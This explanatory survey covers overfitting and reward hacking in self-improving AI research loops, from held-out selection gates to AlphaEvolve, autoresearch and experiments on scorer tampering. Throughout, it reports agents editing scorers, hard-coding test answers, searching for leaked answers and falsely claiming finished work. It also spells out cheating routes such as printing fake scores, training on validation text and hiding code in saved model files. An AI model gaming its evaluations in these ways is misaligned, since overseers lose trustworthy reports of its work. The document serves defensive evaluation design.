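Evidence from automated search is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined software that tunes a model's settings and found that in about 60 per cent of runs, continued searching did not make it settle on worse options. In the rest, reuse of the validation data did some harm. That software chose from a fixed set of settings, whereas *AIRA_2* (2026) examined agents that write whole machine-learning programs and reports a gap between their validation and test scores. It says that reusing the validation set for both search and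 final selection "inevitably leads to overfitting" in long searches. It also attributes the gap to agents that gamed their self-reported scores and to bugs that inflated scores, so the gap does not measure adaptive overfitting alone.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the opposite observation, that the gap is often small, and tries to explain it. The title suggests that the explanation is compression. The reasoning resembles the counting argument behind the Ladder. If a short text is enough to rebuild an agent's final model from the training data, the model can't contain much information about individual test items. On this view, an agent that discovers a better training method is less likely to overfit the test set than one that accumulates hundreds of arbitrary adjustments.

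### Selecting on held-out tasks

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, an agent system from June 2026 that uses a simple held-out gate. RSEA keeps the language model fixed and edits about a page of written advice that the model reads before each task. The advice consists of a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures.

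In each round, the agent attempts one set of tasks, and the model rewrites the advice based on the agent's successes and failures. The loop then scores the new advice on a separate validation set. If the new advice does at least as well as the current advice, it becomes the starting point for the next round. The loop also stores the best version so far and replaces it only when a new version scores strictly higher. This stored version starts empty, so if nothing helps, the agent runs without advice. The final version is then tested on a third set of tasks that the search did not use.

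On text-based household tasks, RSEA's advice raised success from 64.6 to 69.3 per cent (p = 0.015). On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every version of the advice lowered the validation score, so the gate rejected them all. The agent scored 0.437 there, against 0.429 for the same agent without RSEA. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes without a held-out check, scored 0.136 on WebShop but 70.7 per cent on the household tasks, slightly better than RSEA. The gate therefore helped most where the advice was harmful. However, the two methods also write their notes differently, and the WebShop comparison can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the gate.

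Nguyen and colleagues tested the gate's effect by running RSEA on the household tasks without a separate validation set. The resulting advice scored 100 per cent on the tasks that the loop had used to select it and 66.7 per cent on new ones. On new tasks, advice selected with the gate scored 67.3 per cent, and using no advice scored 63.6 per cent. Removing the gate therefore lowered performance on new tasks by only 0.6 points, but a team that relied on the 100 per cent score would have overestimated that performance by 33 points.

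Luck can also distort the validation score in RSEA. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the best validation score rose from 20 to 36 per cent over the run. This 16-point gain passed the gate but did not carry over to the final 60 tasks, where the agent succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time with the advice and 41.7 per cent without it, a difference of one task. Nguyen and colleagues call their loop "monotone-safe" because the stored version never does worse than no advice, but they acknowledge that this is guaranteed only on the validation set.

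### A betting test for each change

RSEA replaces its best version with a changed one if the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), published in the same month as RSEA, calls this rule greedy acceptance and instead uses a statistical test that requires stronger evidence.

The test first compares the current version and the candidate on the same items. It ignores any item that both get right or both get wrong, because such an item doesn't show which is better. Each remaining item is a win if only the candidate gets it right, or a loss if only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss.

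PACE then treats these items as a series of bets. It starts with a stake $E = 1$ and bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate winning the next item:

$$E \leftarrow E\,(1+\lambda) \ \text{after a win}, \qquad E \leftarrow E\,(1-\lambda) \ \text{after a loss}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss. If the items run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

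If wins and losses are equally likely, the game is fair and the average stake after any number of items is still 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching the threshold of 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds throughout the game, so PACE can check after each item and stop early without raising the error rate. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result.

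ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) solving school mathematics problems. A second model proposed edits to their instructions. The gate used the same 40 problems throughout, and a separate 120 were used only to audit its decisions. An accepted edit counted as false if it brought no gain on the audit problems. In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a large gain. In the other, no large gain was available, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run.

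| Setting | Model size | Edits accepted per run, greedy | Edits accepted per run, PACE | False edits, greedy | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 42% | +57 points | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 30% | +54 points | +74 points |
| No large gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 0.3 | 82% | −5 points | 0 |
| No large gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 0.3 | 72% | −3 points | −1 point |
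| No large gain | 3B | 13.3 | 0.0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

PACE found the planted improvement in every run and accepted nothing else. By stopping early, it used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. The evidence is clearest on how many useless edits greedy acceptance lets through. Its effect on accuracy is less certain because each figure averages only three or five runs, and ZayxShawn describes the 20-point difference at 3B as within the variation between runs. Results were similar on a second set of mathematics problems and on science questions, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one test.

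The betting itself added little in these experiments. Like the betting test, a conventional paired test on a fixed number of problems accepted only the planted edit, and it accepted fewer than one edit per run when there was no large gain. The gate's most important feature is that it requires more than a higher score to accept an edit.

PACE also required a very large lead before accepting a candidate. The minimum is eight wins without a loss, so on 40 problems a candidate must at some point be at least 8 problems, or 20 points, ahead. The planted gains were far larger than that. When ZayxShawn planted a gain of about 18 points instead, PACE captured 14 on average, while greedy acceptance captured all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits.

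The size of the bet also matters, so a larger test set would not fully solve this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the items on which the two versions differ. If the errors of the leaf team's old and new classifiers were independent, accuracy would have to rise from 80 to about 87 per cent before the stake tended to grow. Betting a tenth of the stake would lower that threshold to just under 82 per cent, but reaching 20 would then take at least 32 wins.

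### Errors over a whole run

PACE limits errors for each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 1,000 useless edits, a 5 per cent error rate lets up to 50 of them through, and the total has no limit as the run gets longer. ZayxShawn tried a correction for multiple tests, but it was so strict that it sometimes rejected the planted improvement.

The guarantee also assumes that the candidate does not already depend on the test items. An agent that could see the score of every attempt could build the majority-vote answer sheet described earlier, which is right 71 per cent of the time on the test and no better than chance elsewhere. PACE would very probably accept this answer sheet over random guessing, because it answers more of the test items correctly. Using PACE safely therefore requires hiding the scores as well as the items from the agent.

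*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (September 2026) addresses both problems with a method called REUSE. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted each change, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible histories of these decisions, so the guarantee covers the whole run. As a rough calculation, if a gate accepts at most 10 of 1,000 changes, there are about 10²⁵ candidates the agent might propose, depending on the gate's decisions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a margin of error of about 18 points on 1,000 test items and 6 points on 10,000. More refined methods can do better, but a small test set can't reliably confirm small gains over a long run.

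Another approach leaves the search alone and checks its result afterwards. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this "certify-after-search", as opposed to "constrain-during-search". The loop may overfit its validation set, but the team then freezes the chosen model and scores it once on data the loop never used. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) went further and assembled its final test data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the agent had finished. The paper warns that an agent with internet access could have collected the same data, and recommends cutting the connection during the search.

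This kind of final test gives an unbiased estimate for one model, but it works only once and cannot recover the time the loop spent pursuing noise. If the leaf team's classifier scores 84 per cent in validation and 80 per cent on the final photographs, and the team resumes the search because of that result, the final photographs have begun to influence the search. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and turning each one into a validation set after use. To do this, the leaf team would have to pay the pathologist to label a new batch of leaves each time.

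## AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, where an agent may edit only marked code

A gate like PACE selects which edits to keep, but someone must first decide which code the agent may edit. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, the user marks the editable code with comments. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, the agent may edit one file but not another. AlphaEvolve keeps the scoring outside the editable code. In autoresearch, the editable file runs the scorer and prints the result, so the boundary depends largely on the agent following written instructions.

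### AlphaEvolve's markers

AlphaEvolve searches for better versions of a program. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a function called `evaluate` that gives it one or more scores, where higher is better. The user puts the code that AlphaEvolve may change between the comments `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START` and `# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END`. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call the remaining code a skeleton, which connects the editable pieces so that `evaluate` can run them.

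A tutorial from Google Cloud uses the example of fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The editable block contains the code that places the circles. One cycle goes like this:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database of past attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's description of the problem.
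3. A language model proposes edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives a replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a new program.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and returns the sum of the radii. If any circles overlap or stick out of the square, it returns minus infinity and an explanation, which the model can use in later rounds.
6. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in the database.

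The database favours high-scoring programs as parents rather than applying a yes-or-no acceptance test. It also keeps some variety, so a mediocre program with an unusual idea can still have descendants.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result shows why it matters which code is inside the markers. Novikov and colleagues wanted to find ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few individual multiplications as possible. The editable program adjusted a set of numbers until they described a valid method, using a loss to measure how far off they still were. The loss was inside the markers, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it extensively, including by adding random noise to the target that the numbers were supposed to match.

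The evaluator rounded the final numbers to the nearest whole or half number, to rule out methods that were only approximately right, and scored the program on how few multiplications its method needed. AlphaEvolve could therefore change the loss freely without being able to fake a result. If the loop had kept programs with a low loss, rewriting the loss would have been evaluator tampering. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's work of 1969.

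Novikov and colleagues also prompted the model to aim for near-whole numbers. The model could not avoid the rounding, even if it did not follow this instruction.

### What the software enforces

Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a cloud service since July 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Google runs the language models and manages the database and prompts, while the user writes and runs the evaluator and sends back the scores. The service rejects programs with malformed markers and gives each candidate a one-time code to prevent scores from being assigned to the wrong program (Google Cloud, *AlphaEvolve API reference*). It can't check whether the scores are correct.

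According to the tutorial, the model "cannot change how a candidate is scored". It cannot edit the scoring code, because AlphaEvolve rewrites only the code between the markers, but the markers do not restrict what the new code does when it runs. The tutorial runs candidates in a sandbox based on Python's `exec()`, which by itself runs code inside the process that called it. Unless the sandbox adds further limits, a candidate could replace a function that the evaluator relies on at runtime.

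Google Cloud therefore advises users to scan each candidate before running it and to reject any that uses `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`, which give a program access to its surroundings or let it alter other code. It also advises users to check that the code outside the markers hasn't changed. These precautions are sensible, but a list of forbidden names blocks only the methods someone anticipated. This list omits `open`, which a candidate could use to read a file of test answers.

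Another recommendation is to put the scoring code in a separate file that the language model never sees. By default, the service shows the model only the editable blocks, but Google recommends showing it the whole program when the task requires complex reasoning about structure. Hiding the file makes it harder for the model to plan an exploit, but the candidate program might still be able to open the file while it runs.

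### Google's advice on reward hacking

Google Cloud also warns about exploits that leave the evaluator's code intact. If the objective is a weighted sum of several scores, AlphaEvolve may raise whichever is easiest to raise and neglect the others. Google Cloud suggests reducing that score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

Penalties for breaking a rule cause similar trouble. Suppose a company scores delivery routes by subtracting the distance in kilometres and 20 points for each customer skipped. Skipping a customer who adds 50 kilometres to the route then raises the score by 30. Google recommends a much larger penalty and, if the problem continues, adding a sentence to the problem description saying that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. That sentence is only an instruction, whereas an evaluator that returns minus infinity for any skipped customer,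 as the circle-packing one does for overlaps, removes the incentive.

Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* recommends penalties to guide the search without restricting it too much. If most early candidates are invalid and all of those score minus infinity, the scores don't show which came closest to being valid. A penalty suits a preference, such as a shorter working day for drivers, but is riskier for a condition that makes a solution useless when broken.

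A third risk is that a candidate finds inputs on which the evaluator gives a falsely high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google advises fixing the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices, so that the same code always receives the same score. It also suggests running each candidate twice to check that the outputs match, and suspecting any that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer.

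Fixed seeds prevent a candidate from scoring higher by luck on a repeat run, but they also mean every candidate faces the same test. In the tutorial's second example, AlphaEvolve searches for a way to plan short tours of 50 cities, and the evaluator always uses the same five maps. A program could improve on those maps without improving on others, so Google tells users to validate the winners on held-out data after the experiment. The circle-packing example doesn't need this check because its product is the packing itself, which anyone can verify.

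### Gaps in the evaluator

A protected evaluator can still test the wrong thing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on applying AlphaEvolve to many problems, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited gaps in the evaluator's checks. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative somewhere between them.

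*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a case in which the fault was in the inputs. The researchers were studying a step-by-step procedure for smoothing out singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth. They wanted a formula that ranks each stage, with the rank falling as the singularity improves. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found formulas that relied on the number of pieces the procedure had added so far. That number rises at every step, so a formula can use it to make the rank fall whether or not the singularity improves. AlphaEvolve had edited only the code it was allowed to edit, but the researchers had accidentally included this number among the formula's inputs.

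Correcting such design choices took them more time than any other part of the project. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve likewise needed many months to find the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions.

The evaluator therefore stays fixed during a run, but people often change it between runs. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends pausing if the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates, then revising the problem description or the penalties. If the penalties change, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the team has to rescore its earlier programs to tell whether the search has improved on them.

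### Autoresearch's three files

Autoresearch applies an improvement loop to the training of a small language model. It has three main files:

| File | Contents | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare.py` | data preparation, time limit, scoring function | nobody during the research |
| `train.py` | model, training procedure, settings | the agent |
| `program.md` | written instructions for the agent | the human |

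The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, and the validation text contains $N$ bytes, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p_i}{N \ln 2}.$$

A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The agent can't change how text is split, though, because that code is in `prepare.py`, which it may not edit. A better way of splitting might improve the model, but an agent that controlled the splitting could also miscount the bytes.

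Every run trains for five minutes, not counting start-up, so a larger model must make up for getting through less text. `prepare.py` also fixes the validation text, about 21 million tokens, and the length of the passages that the model reads. One cycle, as the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) describes it, has six steps:

1. The agent changes `train.py` to try one idea.
2. It saves the change as a commit, a recorded version that it can later undo.
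3. It runs `train.py` and sends the output to a log file.
4. `train.py` trains the model for five minutes, scores it and prints `val_bpb`.
5. The agent reads the score and the memory use from the log and adds a line to a results table.
6. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the commit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The instructions tell the agent to continue indefinitely without asking for input. In *AutoResearch Explorer*, Karpathy estimates about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight.

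### The editable script reports its own score

The scoring function, `evaluate_bpb`, is in the protected file, `prepare.py`, but `train.py` imports it, calls it and prints the result. The guide, which follows the code as of 28 March 2026, and a separate set of notes, *karpathy/autoresearch*, both describe this setup. The agent therefore has several ways to lower its score without editing `prepare.py`.

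The simplest way to cheat is to replace the line that prints the score with one that prints a made-up number. This leaves the scoring formula unchanged, as EURISKO's rule H59 did.

The agent could also call the real function on a model that can see the tokens it is supposed to predict. During scoring, the model receives a whole passage at once, and its own code in `train.py` has to stop it from using later tokens. If an edit to that code let the model see the next token, `evaluate_bpb` would correctly compute a nearly perfect score. An agent could introduce this leak by accident while trying out a new design. A sudden large improvement would reveal the leak, but a small leak might be mistaken for progress.

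A modified `train.py` could also train on the validation text, which is on the same disk as the training text. The instructions tell the agent to read `prepare.py`, which contains the validation file's name. `prepare.py` also sets the five-minute limit but does not enforce it, because the loop in `train.py` controls when training stops.

The acceptance gate is also just an instruction. The agent reads the log, decides whether the score has improved and writes the results table itself.

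| Rule | AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the editable code | the service rewrites only marked blocks | instruction to the agent |
| Stop at the time limit | the user's evaluator must enforce it | `train.py` stops itself |
| Report the true score | the user's evaluator sends it | `train.py` prints it |
| Keep the better versions | the service's database selects parents | the agent follows `program.md` |
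| Hide the test data | depends on the user's set-up | the data is on the agent's machine |

Some of this would be easy to fix. A separate program could start each run, stop it after the time limit, check that `prepare.py` is unchanged, read the score and decide whether to keep the commit. Scoring is harder to protect, because the scorer has to run a model whose code the agent wrote. The scorer would need to run that model in a separate process, give it only the text up to each point and accept only its prediction for the next token. That would take longer than scoring whole passages at once, which matters when training lasts only five minutes.

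*karpathy/autoresearch* notes that nothing technically stops the agent from removing the time limit or hacking the evaluation, and concludes that the instructions were enough to prevent this, at least with Anthropic's model Claude in this set-up. The published record of Karpathy's own run gives this view some support. Garry's List reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, and the kept changes it lists are ordinary, such as a smaller batch (the amount of text processed per update) and different learning rates. But one well-behaved run is weak evidence about other models or longer searches, particularly once legitimate improvements become hard to find.

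### Whether the gains hold up

Garry's List says that every kept change in Karpathy's run helped. Each did lower the score on the validation text, but the run used that same score to choose which changes to keep. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* reports that Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, saw a 19 per cent improvement overnight on a model of his own. This improvement is also in a validation score, and Lütke reported it himself.

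*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a longer run. Karpathy's original loop improved the score from 1.0069 to about 0.977, or 3 per cent, before levelling off after about 255 experiments. A different search method reached 0.934, a 7 per cent improvement, with the same chip and the same five-minute runs. The time limit therefore can't be why the original loop stalled, and a better proposer could still find improvements. The comparison shows one example run, so luck may account for part of the difference.

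Chance differences in the test text matter less here than in the agent tests with a few dozen tasks, because 21 million tokens give a fairly precise score. But training is also partly random, so a loop that keeps every small improvement will keep some runs that scored better only by chance.

Other gains may be real but specific to short training. Karpathy's agent, for example, kept a change that halved the batch size, with the note "more steps". A model that trains for only five minutes benefits from more frequent updates, but one that trains for days may do better with larger batches. To check, the team would have to train a larger model for longer, with and without the change, because testing on a fresh sample of text would not reveal this problem.

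The score also depends on the machine, which `prepare.py` can't hold constant. On Nvidia's newer B200 chip, the method from *Large Discovery Models* reached 0.902 in 59 runs, compared with 0.934 on the older H100. A faster chip processes more text in five minutes, so the hardware may account for part of that difference. The fair comparison is with other entries on the same hardware, the best of which scored 0.926.

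According to *Autoresearch*, another guide to the code, the set-up downloads 10 files of training text by default, out of a collection of more than 6,500. A team could use some of the remaining files to check the loop's results on fresh text. It could run the first and last versions of `train.py` ten times each, with different random seeds, and score them all on those files. At five minutes a run, the training would take less than two hours.

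## An experiment comparing four levels of protection

In autoresearch, the agent could falsify its own score or train on the validation text. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents cheat in ways like these and which protections prevent it. They ran the same tasks under four levels of protection, from a folder where agents could read and edit everything to one with a protected scorer and blocked test data.

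### The workspace and the agents

Each trial, or episode, starts with a fresh folder containing the data and three scripts. `train_model.py` trains a model, `evaluate.py` computes the score that the agent sees, and `metrics_ref.py` computes the same score separately as a reference. The agent can propose edits to any of these files. A program called the runner applies the edits, runs the training and scoring, and records what happened.

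There were three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables of figures, classifying the small CIFAR-10 pictures, and judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. The agents used one of two small language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) or Qwen1.5 (7 billion). Atinafu and Cohen compared three kinds of behaviour:

- An attack script deliberately altered the scorer and read the test data.
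- A harmless control made no edits at all.
- Ordinary agents, in two designs called `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`, received a request to improve the score, with no suggestion that they tamper with the scorer or look at test data.

The attack script, the control and each ordinary design ran 40 times for every combination of task, model and protection level, for a total of 3,840 episodes.

### How the two locks work

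The four levels, which Atinafu and Cohen call regimes, come from switching two locks on or off.

The scorer lock uses a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The runner compares the hash of `evaluate.py` with the original to detect whether the agent edited it. To protect the official score, the runner computes it with a clean copy of the scoring code kept outside the folder, so rewriting `evaluate.py` doesn't affect the result.

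The test-data lock relies on a log of file accesses. Whenever code in the episode opens a file, the runner records the file's path and the script that opened it, and labels the file as training, validation, test or "leak" (a file that gives away answers). With the lock on, training code that tries to open a test or leak file gets an error, and the log shows a blocked attempt.

The runner counts an episode as cheating only if the reported and reference scores differ and there is also a changed hash or a suspicious log entry. If the scores differ but there is neither, it labels the episode inconclusive.

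| Regime | Scorer locked? | Test data blocked in training? | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents' tampering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mutable` | no | no | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| `evalhashlock` | yes | no | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| `train_deny` | no | yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| `full_locked` | yes | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Attack scripts and controls

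The attack script succeeded in every episode unless both locks were on, because each lock closed only one of the two routes. The results were the same with both models.

The zeros for tampering are partly a result of the experiment's design. When the scorer is locked, the runner replaces the reported score with the one from the clean copy, so the two can't differ. An attack could succeed only by corrupting the clean scoring. The experiment therefore confirms that the locks stopped the attacks they were built for, but provides little evidence about more inventive ones.

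One such attack would use both routes. A scorer has to read the test labels, so an agent that can edit the scorer could make it copy them into a file with an innocuous name. Training code could open that file in the next round, because the test-data lock blocks access by file path. The lock stopped every scripted attempt at leakage, but locking the scorer too would make a loop with many rounds safer, even if leakage were the only concern.

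The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but this was an easy test because the controls edited nothing. It doesn't show whether the detectors would flag an innocent change to `evaluate.py`, such as an added progress message. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to that file as an attempt at tampering.

The controls also produced an unexplained result. In the fully open regime, the reported and reference scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen suggest wrong labels or small differences between copies of the data, but wrong labels should affect both scores equally. The scores also never disagreed under `train_deny`, where `evaluate.py` reported its score in the same way. If disagreements were equally likely in both regimes, the chance of all 11 occurring in the open one would be about 1 in 2,000.

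### Why exactly half?

Ordinary agents tried to tamper with the scorer in half of their episodes without being asked. In the regimes where the scorer was open, these attempts produced reported scores well above the reference, although the reference is less reliable there because it came from the copy of `metrics_ref.py` that the agent could edit. When the scorer was locked, no attempts succeeded.

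The tampering rate of 0.5 pools the two agent designs, which ran equally often. The rate would be the same whether one design tampered in every episode and the other in none, or both tampered in about half of their episodes, so it cannot show which happened.

The two models' matching rates make the first explanation plausible. Qwen has about six times as many parameters as TinyLlama, so the rates would probably differ if tampering depended on a model's skill or judgement. An agent's prompt could push both models towards the same edit. Rounding weakens this argument a little, since 0.5 could mean anything from 45 to 55 per cent.

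The episodes may also have been near-copies of one another. If a model gives almost the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, the 240 episodes for each model and regime contain only six distinct cases (three tasks, each with two designs). Tampering in three of the six would again give a tampering rate of one half. Separate rates for each design and task would show whether this happened.

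The answer affects how to interpret the headline rate, but not the results for the locks. The rate may mean that one way of setting up an agent reliably leads to tampering, rather than that any agent carries a 50 per cent risk. That would still be a useful warning, because the person choosing the set-up might not notice the difference between set-ups.

### What weak models can show

Both models are years behind those that run current improvement loops, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A weaker model may edit the scorer because it can't improve the classifier legitimately, or because it mistakes which file it should change. A stronger model would have less reason to edit the scorer, but could do so more skilfully.

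The agents' weakness could also explain why the log recorded no leakage attempts in 1,920 ordinary episodes. Raising the score by editing `evaluate.py` may take one line, but to benefit from the test data, an agent must write training code that finds the right file, opens it and uses the contents.

More capable agents do look for test answers. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching the web for them. The models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets. The lack of leakage in the Waterloo experiment is therefore a poor reason to leave test data readable.

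The log could also have missed some attempts. It covers file operations inside the episode's own process, so if the training script launched a separate program to read the labels, the log might not record it. Atinafu and Cohen recommend monitoring at the level of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files.

### The cost in running time

Locking the scorer increased the median running time for ordinary agents by 25 to 31 per cent, depending on the model. A loop that used to run 100 experiments overnight would therefore run 76 to 80. Blocking test data alone added only a few per cent. For the controls, both locks together added about 2 per cent.

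Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents editing files and triggering more rounds of scoring, each with its own trusted check, while the controls ran without interruption.

Tampering may also have distorted the comparison. In the open regime, half the ordinary episodes had an altered scorer, and a scorer that just prints a high number finishes sooner than one that tests a model on thousands of items. Some of the time the lock appears to add could therefore be time that tampering saved in the open regime. Comparing only the episodes in which the agent left `evaluate.py` alone would separate the effect of the lock from that of tampering.

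The percentage would also depend on the task. A second scoring run takes about the same time however long the training lasted, so it adds a smaller percentage to a job that trains for hours.

### Routes outside the two locks

Atinafu and Cohen did not test attacks on the operating system or attempts to break out of the workspace, and they list malicious saved files as future work. The clean scorer still has to load the agent's model, and some common Python formats for saved models can run code when opened. An agent could hide code in such a file to interfere with the clean scorer. Running the scorer in its own sandbox and accepting only model formats that contain no code would reduce this risk.

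An agent can also get information about the answers without the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on tasks that offer several shortcuts, including inferring the answer from metadata (information about the task's files rather than their contents). If the leaf team named its test photographs `healthy_001` and `diseased_002`, an agent could read the labels from the filenames even if the label file were hidden.

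A boundary also depends on the services that the sandboxes share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared system for installing software and went on to attack Hugging Face.

### Detecting cheating afterwards

A team can also leave the workspace editable and check for cheating after the agent finishes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could edit the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the script that ran them.

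The main comparison used three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gabor and colleagues checked their work in three ways:

- They held back 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one.
- They flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
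- They asked a language model to read the problem and the solution and judge whether the solution cheated.

People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

Cheating was much rarer than in the Waterloo experiment. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents wrote known test answers into their solutions in 4 of 435 runs and modified the test files in one. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct solutions or contained errors, and the agents wrote in known answers in 9 of 27 runs on those problems. Agents therefore seem more likely to cheat when they can't pass honestly. This may also be why two weak models tampered so often in the Waterloo experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

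Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common set-up. They found no clear overall trend over time, though Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. They caution that models may now cheat on harder problems instead of those in the test. They also cite a cheating rate of 2.3 per cent for GPT-5 on more complex tasks (18 of 789 runs), about three times the rate they measured for it on the sound problems.

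Each detection method had different weaknesses. Hidden test cases flagged 14 solutions from the three commercial agents, and seven of these were cheating. Of the other seven, three relied on rules of thumb that don't solve the problem in general, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed a special case. Three more rule-of-thumb solutions, all from Claude, passed every test, including the hidden cases.

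The check on test files can't detect hard-coded answers, because hard-coding leaves those files unchanged. It did catch the only modification, in which Gemini removed the time limit on the tests, but Gemini's solution was also correct under the original script. In several other runs, Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. A rule that treats every such change as cheating would reject correct work.

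The language-model judge, GPT-5, did best. It raised one false alarm on the sound problems and missed no known case. On the nine flawed problems it raised two false alarms and missed two cases, mostly where people could also disagree about what counted as cheating. However, the comparison included only 12 true cases, and Gabor and colleagues did not check every solution the methods passed. They expect large software projects to be harder to judge than short contest programs.

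A judge has to recognise each cheat, whereas a clean external scorer makes every edit to the workspace scorer useless, including edits nobody anticipated. But the external scorer can't stop an agent from memorising test cases it is allowed to read, which a judge may notice. In an improvement loop, if the judge runs after the gate has accepted a change, later rounds may already have built on the cheat, and the team has to discard those rounds too.

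### An audit that rejected six proposals out of six

*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed evaluator with a check on each proposed edit. The system trains a coding agent's language model and rewrites the agent's harness at the same time. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, proposes the harness edits. It may change the prompts, tools and main loop, but not the training system. The evaluator counts a software repair as successful only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

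The harness controls what the agent sees, so an edit to the harness could give the agent access to the hidden tests by putting them in its prompt. Chen and colleagues disabled this access in the starting harness and added a gate that rejects any detected attempt to restore it.

To check the gate, they inspected the code of five harnesses that the system had admitted in the main run and found no access to hidden tests. In a separate search, where the agent's model stayed fixed, the gate rejected all six proposals over six rounds because each tried to restore that access, so the search admitted no new harness.

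Chen and colleagues caution that inspecting the code does not rule out other ways for information to reach the agent. They also caution that six rejections don't establish a general rate at which attacks succeed, or show that the system needs both the disabled access and the gate. Six rejections are also too few to show that the gate is reliable, since a gate that missed a third of attempts would still catch six in a row about 9 per cent of the time.

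The six rejections do suggest that the threat was real in that search. Because the route was open, the search spent every round on proposals it had to throw away. EvilGenie avoids this problem by writing its hidden test cases to disk only after the agent has stopped, so its software doesn't need to recognise attempts to read them. In CoHARL's main experiment, validating harnesses added about 10 per cent to the computation used for training, not counting the proposer's own.

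An earlier pilot shows why Chen and colleagues wanted an evaluator based on tests. When a smaller model was trained on a mixture of test results and a judge's verdicts, the rate at which it falsely claimed to have finished its work rose from 31 to 78 per cent within ten training steps.

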